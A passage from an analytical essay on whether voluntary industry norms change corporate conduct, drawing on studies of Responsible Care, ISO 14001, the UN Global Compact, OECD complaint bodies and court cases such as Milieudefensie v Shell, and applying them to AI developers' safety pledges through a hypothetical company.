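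Responsible Care contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste with a programme to use less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify their assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

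King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, though the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That version of the test provides little evidence about the original members, because it estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left after the programme began. Members did not improve faster than non-members in any version.

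The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. If they are right, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, because the improvement it prompted came from companies that had made no promise. They also say that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

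The results for accidents are much more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instrument was regulatory pressure over pollution, which influenced whether companies joined but, they argue, not how many accidents their plants had. With this instrument, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. With matching, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year. However, according to Vidovic and colleagues, the same two economists found worse pollution among members in the programme's early years.

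Companies apparently changed their conduct on safety without outside audits, probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A code of safety practices can help managers prevent losses they already want to avoid.

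Members may also have benefited in a way that did not depend on lowering their emissions. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major crisis in the industry, then decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This fits the idea that members share a reputation, which the body protects. If outsiders cannot tell whether members are reducing pollution, the body can protect that reputation even when they are not.

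The association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. From 2005, accredited outside auditors had to examine members' headquarters and a number of their plants, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certification every three years. The reform is an unusually good test of whether the programme's problem was a lack of monitoring, because researchers can compare the same programme in the same industry before and after the change.

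In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. They used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and corrected for self-selection. Their 2013 draft of the article had reported that emissions from members' plants fell relative to those of other plants after certification began, although the rate of decline did not change. Berliner and Prakash cited this earlier work as evidence that monitoring had significantly changed members' conduct.

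Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied a similar test to 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. The audits may still have had a small benefit, or a benefit at only some plants. The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, is more confident. In its *Responsible Care Overview*, it tells readers not to just take its word for the programme's value, because outside auditors must confirm that companies meet the requirements.

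The auditors' task may explain the disappointing results. They certify that a company has a management system with goals and procedures, not that its emissions are below a particular level. A company can pass honestly while its procedures do little to reduce pollution. Bromley and Powell call this means-ends decoupling. The share of Responsible Care activities covered by laws and regulations also rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002, according to figures cited by Vidovic and colleagues, so auditors were often checking things that every chemical company already had to do.

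### ISO 14001

The association modelled its audits on those for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard at the centre of Prakash and Potoski's theory of clubs. To be certified, a facility must show an outside auditor that it has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them. The standard does not limit how much a facility pollutes.

Some careful studies have found that certification helps. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. These results are more encouraging than the record of Responsible Care, whose audits are similar.

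Other researchers found no such benefit. According to Vidovic and colleagues, King and colleagues (2005) concluded that a certificate is a sign to outsiders that a facility is working on its management system but does not predict lower emissions. Berliner and Prakash cite Dahlström and colleagues (2003), who found that certification did not improve the regulatory performance of British facilities. Some of the most favourable early studies relied on surveys in which managers reported how well certification had worked, and those managers had probably chosen it themselves.

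Reviews of this research have not settled the question. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 papers and warned that researchers' similar aims and methods tend to produce optimistic results. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) still described earlier findings as "scattered and inconclusive".

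The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) reported newer, preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada, covering 83 countries over more than two decades. A 1% increase in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14% reduction in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. This does not show that certified companies caused the reduction, because countries where more companies seek certificates may also be tightening their environmental laws or moving from heavy industry to services. Standards bodies also have an interest in showing that their standards work.

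### Could the learning take longer than the studies?

Defenders of the Global Compact can reply that these studies measure the wrong thing, and measure it too soon. Ruggie meant the Compact to work through gradual learning. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact had kept its "entry barrier intentionally low" so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. If so, we should expect companies with more concerns to join, and the Compact may even have needed them to. The new policies and programmes that KLD counted as strengths could be an early stage of a process that takes ten years or more to affect a supply chain.

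Learning could also spread to non-members, which would obscure the benefit in a difference-in-differences study. King and Lenox's results are compatible with this, because non-members improved faster after Responsible Care began.

Rasche, Waddock and McIntosh (2013) argue that discussion gradually socialises companies into new rules. Berliner and Prakash find little evidence for this and object that supporters of the view offer only minimal data. They also discuss Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz (2013), who consider active local networks crucial because members learn from one another there. The United States has such a network, so if they are right, American members should have been among those that improved.

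The reply would be more convincing with a prediction of when improvement should appear. If it is right, long-standing members should eventually have fewer serious problems than recent ones, and companies that adopt policies should later reduce the harm those policies address. A panel that ends in 2010 cannot rule this out for companies that joined late in the decade. Yearly ratings also cannot show how members respond to complaints against them, which Calvin Thrall studied in 2021. But King and Lenox had about six years of data after Responsible Care began, and members' emissions did not fall faster than before. The fall in accidents suggests that companies learn from one another when the lessons also save them money, but it gives less reason to expect that learning will persuade them to accept a lasting loss.

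### Which features go with changed conduct?

King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for revising the rules. Responsible Care had a forum from the start and later added third-party audits, so on King's view neither is enough by itself.

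The best example of outside pressure in this research is the US nuclear power industry. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a member. In one case the regulator inspected and ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

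The nuclear power industry alone cannot establish whether companies that sign generally behave differently from those that do not. It had few companies and limited competition, and an accident at one plant could threaten them all. Any of these conditions might have made cooperation easier. The regulator also had legal powers, so the case may show that a voluntary norm works well when backed by a binding one.

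There is somewhat better evidence that companies follow a norm when it serves their own interests. The accident study covered thousands of plants and corrected for self-selection in two ways, both of which showed a reduction in accidents. However, one estimate was more than four times the other, and membership might have coincided with other investments in safety. The contrast between accidents and pollution also comes from only one industry.

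Audits have the most mixed record. They accompanied better performance in several studies of ISO 14001 but had no measurable average effect when Responsible Care introduced them. Both programmes audited management systems, so these results may not apply to audits that measure emissions directly or lead to penalties for exceeding a limit. Berliner and Prakash add that strict monitoring is expensive and that it can discourage companies from joining, as the detection model also implies.

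## Do investors, customers, employees and campaigners expect more from a company that cites a norm?

In the detection model described earlier, a company that is caught breaking a promise loses money. Much of that loss comes from customers who leave, investors who sell, employees who resign and campaigners who protest. A non-binding norm works through such pressure only if citing it raises what people expect of the company, people notice when the company falls short, and they respond in ways that hurt it. In the model, whether people notice determines the chance of detection, while their expectations and responses determine the size of the loss. If Marlow's customers would all leave over a skipped safety test but never hear about it, Marlow can skip the test without losing any of them.

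It is hard to show that citing a norm raises expectations, because people also object to harm when a company has promised nothing. Suppose Marlow has cited the guideline and a rival hasn't, and each launches a model that helps someone build a weapon. If each loses 8% of its customers, Marlow's customers evidently care about weapons but not about the citation. If Marlow loses 12% and the rival 8%, the extra four percentage points would be the effect of having made a promise. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a survey in which people say they want safe AI.

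### Do members answer their critics?

The most detailed evidence concerns campaigners. *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021) examines whether members of the Global Compact are more likely to answer complaints publicly. It uses the records of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which looks for unanswered allegations against companies, asks each company for a formal reply, and publishes the reply or reports that there was none. Most complaints come from unions, small campaign groups and others who struggle to reach an international audience, so a company can usually keep a complaint from becoming widely known by not responding. The records leave out most major scandals, because companies tend to respond to those without being asked.

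The centre had approached companies 3,846 times since 2004. Thrall kept the 1,515 cases involving companies on Forbes magazine's list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Members replied in about 88% of their cases, compared with about 67% for non-members.

Companies that reply anyway might be more likely to join, so Thrall compared each company with itself before and after joining. He also controlled for changes that affected all companies in a given year, the company's size, the number of earlier complaints against it and the freedom of civil society groups in the countries concerned. A company was 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply as a member, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 24.0.

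Another possibility is that members receive complaints that are easier to answer. To test this, Thrall took 81 complaints that each named at least four companies and compared members with non-members accused in the same complaint. Across all 81, members were still much more likely to reply. When Doctors without Borders complained about access to medicine, for example, 10 of 11 members replied, compared with two of five non-members. But when the campaign group Dream for Darfur complained about human rights, two of three members replied, compared with 12 of 14 non-members.

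| Comparison | Members' additional chance of replying, in percentage points | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| All members with all non-members, no adjustment | 20.3 | 1,515 |
| The same company before and after joining, with controls | 14.6 | 1,264 |
| Companies accused in the same complaint, with controls | 22.6 | 444 |
| Instrumental variables, six versions | 20.3 to 32.9 | 1,260 to 1,509 |

As Thrall acknowledges, the comparison within complaints probably overstates the difference because it cannot remove lasting differences between companies. His instrumental-variable estimates have the same limitation. His instruments were the previous year's membership rates among large companies in the same country and among those in the same industry. Berliner and Prakash used similar instruments, and the same doubt applies here, because growing sensitivity to campaigners in one country could lead companies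 both to join and to answer complaints. Thrall controls for industry and for the freedom of civil society, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

Thrall does not interpret the 14.6-point estimate as the effect of joining. A new chief executive who cares about human rights might both sign the Compact and tell staff to answer complaints. Thrall argues that even then, membership and openness would rise together, which is the opposite of what he would expect if companies joined to bluewash. This argument isn't entirely convincing. A company that wants to use the UN's name as cover has a good reason to answer its critics, because it can mention the UN in its reply.

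### Borrowed legitimacy or higher expectations?

Thrall's explanation is that membership makes replying less risky. A reply draws attention to an allegation that few people might otherwise have seen. In 2013 the Korean trading company Posco Daewoo acknowledged that it used cotton from Uzbekistan and described its efforts against forced labour there. About two weeks later, its shares had fallen to their lowest price in several months. A Compact member can draw on the UN's legitimacy to present an incident as a lapse by a responsible company instead of a sign of its true character.

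The Danish shipping company Maersk ignored the centre's request in 2007, before it joined the Compact in 2009. A year after it joined, a union federation alleged that workers for a Maersk contractor had assaulted dockworkers in Mumbai. This time Maersk replied, and it ended by pointing out that it had signed the Compact. The British security company G4S replied both before and after joining. The reply it sent as a member, about its work in the West Bank, included the full text of an article from the Danish UN Association that praised it for joining. Thrall notes that the association has no formal affiliation with the UN.

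Higher expectations could produce the same statistics. If campaigners consider a silent member a hypocrite, members may reply because silence now harms them more. Thrall rejects this explanation, arguing that the complaints are too obscure for silence to hurt anyone's reputation much. His inference is reasonable, but he did not measure what campaigners expected of members or how they judged companies that stayed silent.

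The number of complaints does not establish that campaigners pursue companies that have made promises, either. At the time of a case, members had already faced 5.25 complaints on average and non-members 3.07, but complaints and memberships both accumulate over time. Thrall gives the example of a company that receives five complaints before joining and one afterwards. Its average number of earlier complaints is two for the cases before it joined and five for the case after, even though campaigners are not pursuing it any harder.

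Thrall also doubts that members reply because they have learned from one another, as Ruggie hoped they would. Learning should take years, while a company can mention the UN as soon as it joins. Thrall counts companies as members from their first year, but his estimate averages over all years of membership, so gradual learning could still explain part of the estimated effect.

### Is answering a complaint a change of conduct?

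Replying is a more demanding test than writing a policy, because a reply can harm the company and the company does not control what happens next. Managers can also decide whether to reply, whereas working conditions at thousands of suppliers are outside their control. Thrall therefore considers replying a useful intermediate measure, but he counts any public reply, including one that denies everything.

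A reply can lead a company to change its conduct even when it did not intend to. In 2005 the centre asked the jeweller Tiffany about gems that it imported from Burma through a loophole in US law. Tiffany replied that it would continue, because the imports were legal. Two days after the centre posted the reply, under pressure from campaign groups that had seen it, Tiffany announced that it would stop. Thrall expects companies that reply to be more likely to resolve complaints, partly because they can be held to what they said. He had no data to test this, and he warns against reading his results as evidence that members provide more remedies.

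Members therefore seem to treat their critics differently, which matters to people who have no court or regulator to turn to. But Berliner and Prakash's results give little reason to think that members also do less of what the critics complain about.

### Do investors notice?

Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use that to predict the return for the days around an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the "abnormal return". If investors learn that a company has broken a promise and expect the breach to cost it money, the abnormal return should be negative.

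The evidence on how investors respond when companies join voluntary programmes is mixed. Janney, Dess and Forlani (2009), in *Glass Houses?*, studied 175 global companies that announced they were joining the Global Compact. They argued that the yearly report gives stakeholders valuable information. They found support for joining, but returns differed markedly between groups of companies. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* found that companies lost value when they joined Climate Leaders, a US government programme for reducing greenhouse gas emissions, while those that joined Ceres, which asks for more general environmental commitments, saw no significant change.

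A fall in the share price when a company joins may mean that investors expect the company to keep its promise, since they would otherwise have little reason to sell. The reaction to Climate Leaders therefore suggests that investors expected companies to spend money on cutting emissions. The lack of a reaction to Ceres would then mean that they expected a general commitment to change little. But the losses were larger at poorly governed companies, so investors may instead have seen joining as a sign that managers were careless with shareholders' money.

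Investors also seem to react when the Compact publicly lists a member as "non-communicating" for missing a report. Amer (2015), in *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, found an average abnormal return of −1.6% over the five trading days around the listing. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $160 million, far more than the cost of writing a report. This is the most direct evidence that investors punish a company for breaking a promise it made under a norm. But a company that misses its deadline may have other problems, and investors may be reacting to those. The listing also comes before expulsion, so Amer's estimate does not measure the effect of expulsion.

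Share prices reacted less to serious accusations than to missed paperwork. Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, studied 225 accusations from the centre whose records Thrall used. All were against companies from richer countries over alleged abuses in poorer ones. None of the companies was expected to face a legal penalty, so any loss would have reflected reputation alone. The average abnormal return over five days was −0.15%, which was not statistically significant. Results were similar for weekly and monthly returns.

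The study has enough cases to rule out a large average loss, but not a small one. A rough calculation based on how widely the returns varied gives a 95% interval from a loss of 0.7% to a gain of 0.4%. Investors may therefore have imposed a penalty that the study could not detect. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.7% loss would be $700 million.

Engelen and colleagues then tested whether investors reacted more strongly in some circumstances. The amount of newspaper coverage, a supporting report from a campaign group, and having the company's name in the headline made no significant difference. The only significant factor was coverage in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal, which was associated with returns about two percentage points lower in their regressions. Just 23 cases had such coverage, and with so many factors tested, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

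Two of their checks bear on whether norms raise expectations. Stock market reactions were no different after June 2011, when the UN endorsed its Guiding Principles, and the results were similar when the analysis controlled for membership of the Global Compact. The second check is limited because it does not test whether investors punish members more than non-members for the same abuse. Engelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the stock market has not absorbed society's changed expectations about human rights, and they favour binding rules.

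Other research found that investors do react to misconduct. Borisova and Rockinger, in *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles*, studied news about listed companies between 2009 and 2015 and found that share prices fell significantly on the day of the announcement. They also analysed each principle separately and identified those associated with stronger economic and legal consequences. They used the Compact's principles to choose which news to study, so their results show how investors respond to certain kinds of misconduct, whether or not the company had promised to avoid it.

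These findings are easier to reconcile if investors care mainly about future profits. According to earlier research that Engelen and colleagues review, share prices fall most when a company has cheated people who do business with it, such as customers and investors, because those people may go elsewhere or demand better terms. Harm to anyone else has little effect on share prices unless it brings fines or lawsuits. On this account, when a company breaches a norm it has cited, investors react if the breach changes what they expect the company to earn, not because they judge it to be wrong.

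Share prices can also fail to reflect damage done by people other than investors. Engelen and colleagues cite research that found no significant fall in BP's shares relative to comparable companies after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but lasting damage to its reputation with consumers. A company may also lose recruits or goodwill too gradually for investors to notice on any single day.

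### Can a pledge lower expectations instead?

A company's pledge can also change what people expect of the government. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, government officials and activists, whom they reached with help from the environmental group Audubon. Experiments avoid the self-selection that affects studies of real members, because the researchers decide what participants learn about a programme.

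Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter environmental regulation. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they might be expected to recognise a weak programme more easily than voters. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which makes sense because a programme with only some members leaves an obvious reason to regulate the others.

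Malhotra, writing for his business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), describes such programmes as a signal that companies are trying to solve a problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. People who accept this signal may be right to drop their demand for a law if the programme achieves most of what the law would at a lower cost. But they get little in return for giving up the law if the programme resembles the early years of Responsible Care, when members did not cut pollution faster than non-members.

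A pledge could also have the opposite effect, by convincing people that a problem is serious enough to need a law. The experiments tested environmental programmes, and people may reason differently about a technology they know less well. The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, whereas legislation depends on lobbying, party politics and events. Malhotra and colleagues themselves describe limits to how far private regulation can influence policy.

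A promise to follow a norm can give campaigners a standard to quote against the company, but it can also give officials a reason to leave the company alone. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether people find out when the company breaks the promise.

### Pressure on AI developers

None of these studies measured reactions to an AI safety pledge, but they suggest that investors will be a weak check on the risks that safety frameworks address. If Marlow's model leaks a hospital's records, the hospital may cancel its contract, and investors can estimate the lost revenue. But if the model helps a stranger grow a pathogen, most of the victims will never have been Marlow's customers. Investors might still sell if they expected lawsuits or a government ban, but they would then be reacting largely to the possibility of legal action. A developer whose shares are not publicly traded has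 no daily share price to worry about.

Investors can put pressure on a developer in other ways, and what they ask for matters. If a shareholder proposal invokes an international norm, for example by calling for due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles, its supporters can compare the company's answer with a published text, which they can't do if the proposal only asks the company to "take AI safety seriously". The investor coalition described earlier falls between the two, since it wanted technology companies to publish AI principles.

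Business customers have a more practical option, which is to make certification a condition of purchase. A hospital that requires its AI supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has made its expectation explicit, can ask to see the certificate, and can refuse to buy without it. All three claims could hold here, even if nobody at the hospital feels strongly about the standard. As with Responsible Care, though, the certificate covers the supplier's management system, not the safety of a particular model. A buyer that asks only for "safe and responsible AI" gets even less assurance, because almost any supplier can say that it offers this.

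Campaigners and politicians can quote a company's pledge when they criticise it, as British parliamentarians did in a letter to Google about the Seoul commitments. Thrall's results suggest that a developer with a respected public partner may be more willing to answer such criticism, and that its answer may rely heavily on the partnership. But his sample covered obscure complaints that companies could safely ignore. Criticism of a famous AI developer may attract attention whether or not the developer replies, in which case the legitimacy it gains from a partner would have less influence on its decision to respond.

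Employees are the most likely to notice a breach, since they know which tests the company ran and who overruled the results. Their protests are also the hardest to attribute to a norm. An engineer who signs a letter calling for slower development may have feared the technology long before her employer made any commitment. The norm's role is clearer if employees cite a specific promise and ask managers to keep it, particularly if managers had resisted the same request before the company made that promise.

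## Can a complaint body or a court hold a company to a non-binding norm?

Investors and campaigners can punish a company for breaking a promise, but they have no authority to decide whether it did. A National Contact Point can examine a complaint under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to do anything. A judge can issue orders only to enforce a legal duty, so a non-binding norm matters in court only if a law gives the judge a reason to consult it.

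### Complaints to a National Contact Point

Individuals and organisations from any country can file a complaint. The office in the country where the problem arose normally handles it. If that country has not adhered to the Guidelines, the office in the company's home country can handle the complaint, according to the UK NCP's *Initial assessment* of a trade union's complaint against a bank. Kenya has no such office, so workers who labelled data for Marlow there could complain in Marlow's home country.

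In an initial assessment, officials decide only whether the issues deserve further examination. The British office doesn't name the parties unless it accepts the complaint or they agree to be named, so a complaint that it rejects may do the company little harm. If officials accept a complaint, they offer their "good offices", usually mediation, which the company may refuse. The office then publishes a final statement, often with recommendations. Some offices also determine whether the company observed the Guidelines. Officials are supposed to check, often about a year later, whether the company has done what it agreed to or what they recommended.

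A company that refuses to take part usually risks only a critical statement, but some governments go further. When China Gold International Resources did not respond to a complaint about its mine in Tibet, Canada's office announced in 2015 that this would count against the company if it asked for government help with trade.

The offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). They closed 56 cases that year, many of them filed earlier. They had rejected 26 of these at the initial assessment and accepted 30. Seven of the accepted cases ended in agreement, or one in eight of all closed cases. The OECD's percentages imply that 12 cases went to mediation and three of those produced an agreement, so the other four agreements apparently came about without mediation. In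 civil society cases concluded in 2024, the offices facilitated three agreements and the parties reached a fourth by themselves, according to OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*.

Individuals filed 71% of the new complaints in 2025, but their complaints were the least likely to be accepted. Among the cases closed that year, the offices had accepted 39% of those from individuals and 86% of those from campaign groups. The OECD suggests that individuals may struggle to build a viable case and may misunderstand what the offices can do.

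Of the accepted cases that ended without agreement, 39% did so mainly because the company declined mediation. The share was 59% a year earlier, so companies have become more willing to mediate. Officials issued determinations in seven cases, all against the company. The average case took about 29 months, roughly twice the recommended 12 to 14.

The last step, follow-up, is the weakest, though it is the one that would show whether companies changed their conduct. Officials had planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up their recommendations in only six cases. Two of the companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, officials recorded the parties' views without reaching a conclusion.

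A complaint against the brewer Heineken did produce a remedy. In 2015, former workers at Bralima, its subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, complained to the Dutch office on behalf of 168 people. They alleged that Bralima had dismissed workers unlawfully during the civil war and cooperated with the rebels who controlled the area. Heineken agreed to mediation, and in 2017 the parties reached a settlement that included payments to the workers. Heineken also agreed to improve its policy on operating in conflict zones. The company sells beer under its own name to consumers worldwide, so it probably had more to lose by refusing than most companies would.

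Uber drivers had less success with the same office. In April 2021 an international alliance of drivers complained about pay, safety and the way Uber blocks or deactivates drivers' accounts. Mediation never began because the parties could not agree on its terms. In May 2025 the office found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways, one of which concerned deactivation. Officials found shortcomings there in transparency, non-discrimination and the handling of grievances, and pointed to the risks of algorithmic decisions. The office recommended changes, but the drivers got no agreement. The case still shows that officials can examine automated decisions under general business guidelines, without any norm written for AI.

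Other complaints have concerned surveillance and personal data. A research centre acting for 474 civil society groups in Myanmar complained to the Norwegian office about the telecommunications company Telenor, which had decided to sell its Myanmar subsidiary to a Lebanese investment company. In mediation, the parties agreed in a memorandum of understanding to explore a relief scheme for people whose digital records put them at risk, but they later disagreed over the scheme. In December 2025 the office found Telenor's human rights due diligence insufficient and recommended that the company keep working on the scheme.

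An earlier British case concerned Gamma International, which sold surveillance software that activists said Bahrain had used against them. The UK National Contact Point could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it criticised the company's lack of a human rights policy and due diligence. A National Contact Point cannot force a company to hand over its records, which would seriously hamper a complaint about a secret sale or an unpublished safety test.

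Complaints about technology may become more common. The information and communication sector accounted for 13 of the 120 complaints in 2025, nearly double its usual share, and the OECD expects that its new guidance on responsible AI may affect the offices' role. OECD Watch acknowledges in its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) that many complaints have contributed to remedies and changed business practices, but it concludes that voluntary standards are not enough and calls for binding regulation. The network has long campaigned for such regulation, but the official figures on follow-up give it good reason to doubt that recommendations alone change much.

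### How a judge can use a norm that does not bind

Legislators often write legal duties in general terms because they cannot foresee every danger. Suppose a hospital sues Marlow over harm from an untested model, under a law that requires "reasonable care" but doesn't mention testing. The judge has to decide what a careful developer would have done. If a widely endorsed international guideline recommends testing before release, the hospital can cite it as evidence. If Marlow lost, it would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, not for breaking the guideline. It could lose even if it had never endorsed the guideline, although an endorsement would make it harder for Marlow to argue that the guideline is too strict.

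The best-known attempt to use soft law in this way is Milieudefensie v Shell. The environmental group Milieudefensie and other organisations sued the oil company in the Netherlands in 2019. Under the Dutch Civil Code, a company acts unlawfully if it violates an unwritten standard of proper social conduct. In May 2021 the Hague District Court ruled that this standard required Shell to cut the emissions associated with its business and products by a net 45% by the end of 2030, relative to 2019.

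The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) later summarised the district court's reasoning. Human rights treaties do not bind Shell directly, but the district court used the values they protect, including the right to life, to interpret the standard of care. It drew on the UN Guiding Principles to conclude that every company is expected to respect human rights wherever it operates, and cannot simply follow the measures states take. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also address harm directly linked to their products through business relationships. This was crucial because about 95% of the emissions came from Shell's suppliers and customers, mainly from burning the fuels it sold. The district court required Shell to make a significant effort to reduce these emissions, and to achieve the required reduction in its own.

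The Guiding Principles do not address how far a company should cut its emissions. The district court took the figure from climate scientists' finding that a 45% cut in global emissions by 2030, relative to 2010, would give the best chance of avoiding the most severe warming.

In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order requiring Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45%. The court still found that Shell "has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change", citing the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines and noting that Shell had endorsed both. But it could not establish that the obligation amounted to 45% "or any other percentage".

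Shell already planned to cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought to half their 2016 level by 2030. This would put them more than 45% below their 2019 level, and the court saw no impending breach. The judges did not think they could apply a global average to the emissions of one company's customers. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, for example, Shell's total would rise even though global emissions might fall. The judges also doubted that an order would work. Other companies had produced about two-thirds of the fuel Shell sold. Shell could comply by no longer reselling that fuel, and another trader could take over the business.

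Lawyers have avoided treating the judgment as a complete victory for Shell. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the court recognised a duty of care for oil and gas companies in general. The international lawyer Nollkaemper argues in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost* that the ruling should not be read as an authoritative finding that companies have no obligation to reduce emissions. But Shell did not have to change any investments because of the judgment. Milieudefensie objects, according to Insurance Journal (2026), that an obligation without a target is too non-binding. Soft law had helped establish a legal duty, but for the moment that duty was about as hard to enforce as soft law.

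A more precise norm would be easier for a judge to apply. If a pledge specifies a test and a limit, the judge can compare the company's conduct with them and doesn't have to derive a limit from global scientific evidence. When the company sets the limit itself, as under the Seoul commitments, the judge would still have to decide whether a careful company would have chosen the same limit.

The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) argues that the law gives judges a solid basis for imposing a specific percentage. The Supreme Court will consider only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and explained its reasoning adequately, not new facts. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the court's Advocate General should publish an opinion in late 2026 or early 2027, with the judgment to follow in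 the second or third quarter of 2027.

Milieudefensie has also started a second case that avoids the disputed percentage. According to Manifest's *Shell Faces Renewed Legal Pressure Over Future Oil and Gas Investment* (2026), the new case asks the court to stop Shell from bringing new oil and gas fields into production and relies heavily on what Shell has told investors about its plans. Shell replies that other producers would develop the same resources.

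### Published policies and parent companies

In a different kind of case, claimants in England have used a parent company's own policies as evidence that it is liable for harm done by a subsidiary. The parent can be liable if it took enough part in managing the harmful activity to owe a duty of care to the people affected, and its policies may help to show that it did. Owning the subsidiary's shares is not normally enough to make it liable.

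In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's operator and its British parent, Vedanta, in London, alleging that the mine had poisoned their water. Vedanta had published reports on how it oversaw environmental standards across its group. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent could owe a duty of care if its group-wide policy contained errors that led to harm, or if it took active steps to make subsidiaries follow the policy. Lord Briggs added that a parent might also be responsible if it claimed in published materials to exercise a degree of control that it did not, because it would then have abandoned a responsibility it had publicly accepted.

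In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people sued Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills in the Niger Delta. Two lower courts decided that the claimants had no arguable case against the parent, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It rejected the idea that group-wide policies can never create a duty of care, and criticised the Court of Appeal for judging the evidence before the companies had disclosed their internal documents, which might show who really made decisions about safety.

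Both rulings decided whether an English court could hear the case, not whether the parent company had done anything wrong. To sue the foreign subsidiary alongside its parent, the claimants had to show that their claim against the parent raised a real issue for trial. At trial they would still have had to prove that the parent owed them a duty, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their losses. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided those points. In Okpabi, the High Court was still dealing with preliminary issues in 2025.

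The rulings still matter outside mining and oil. Suppose Marlow's parent company publishes a policy that its safety board will review every model its subsidiaries release. Someone harmed by a model the board never reviewed could cite the policy as evidence that the parent had taken responsibility for the review. The policy might be enough to get the case to trial, where the parent would have to disclose its records, but it would not decide the case.

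### From guideline to statute

Legislators can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a norm into law. France did this in 2017 with its duty of vigilance law, which turned the main steps of due diligence into legal duties for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment from its own operations, subsidiaries, and regular suppliers and subcontractors. If a company ignores a formal notice for three months, a judge can order it to comply. People who suffer harm that a proper plan would have prevented can claim damages.

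The French parliament also wanted to fine companies that had no plan, but the Constitutional Council struck out the fines before the law took effect. It considered terms such as "human rights" and "reasonable" measures too vague to justify punishment. Such wording lets a guideline cover every industry, but it became a problem when the state wanted to impose penalties.

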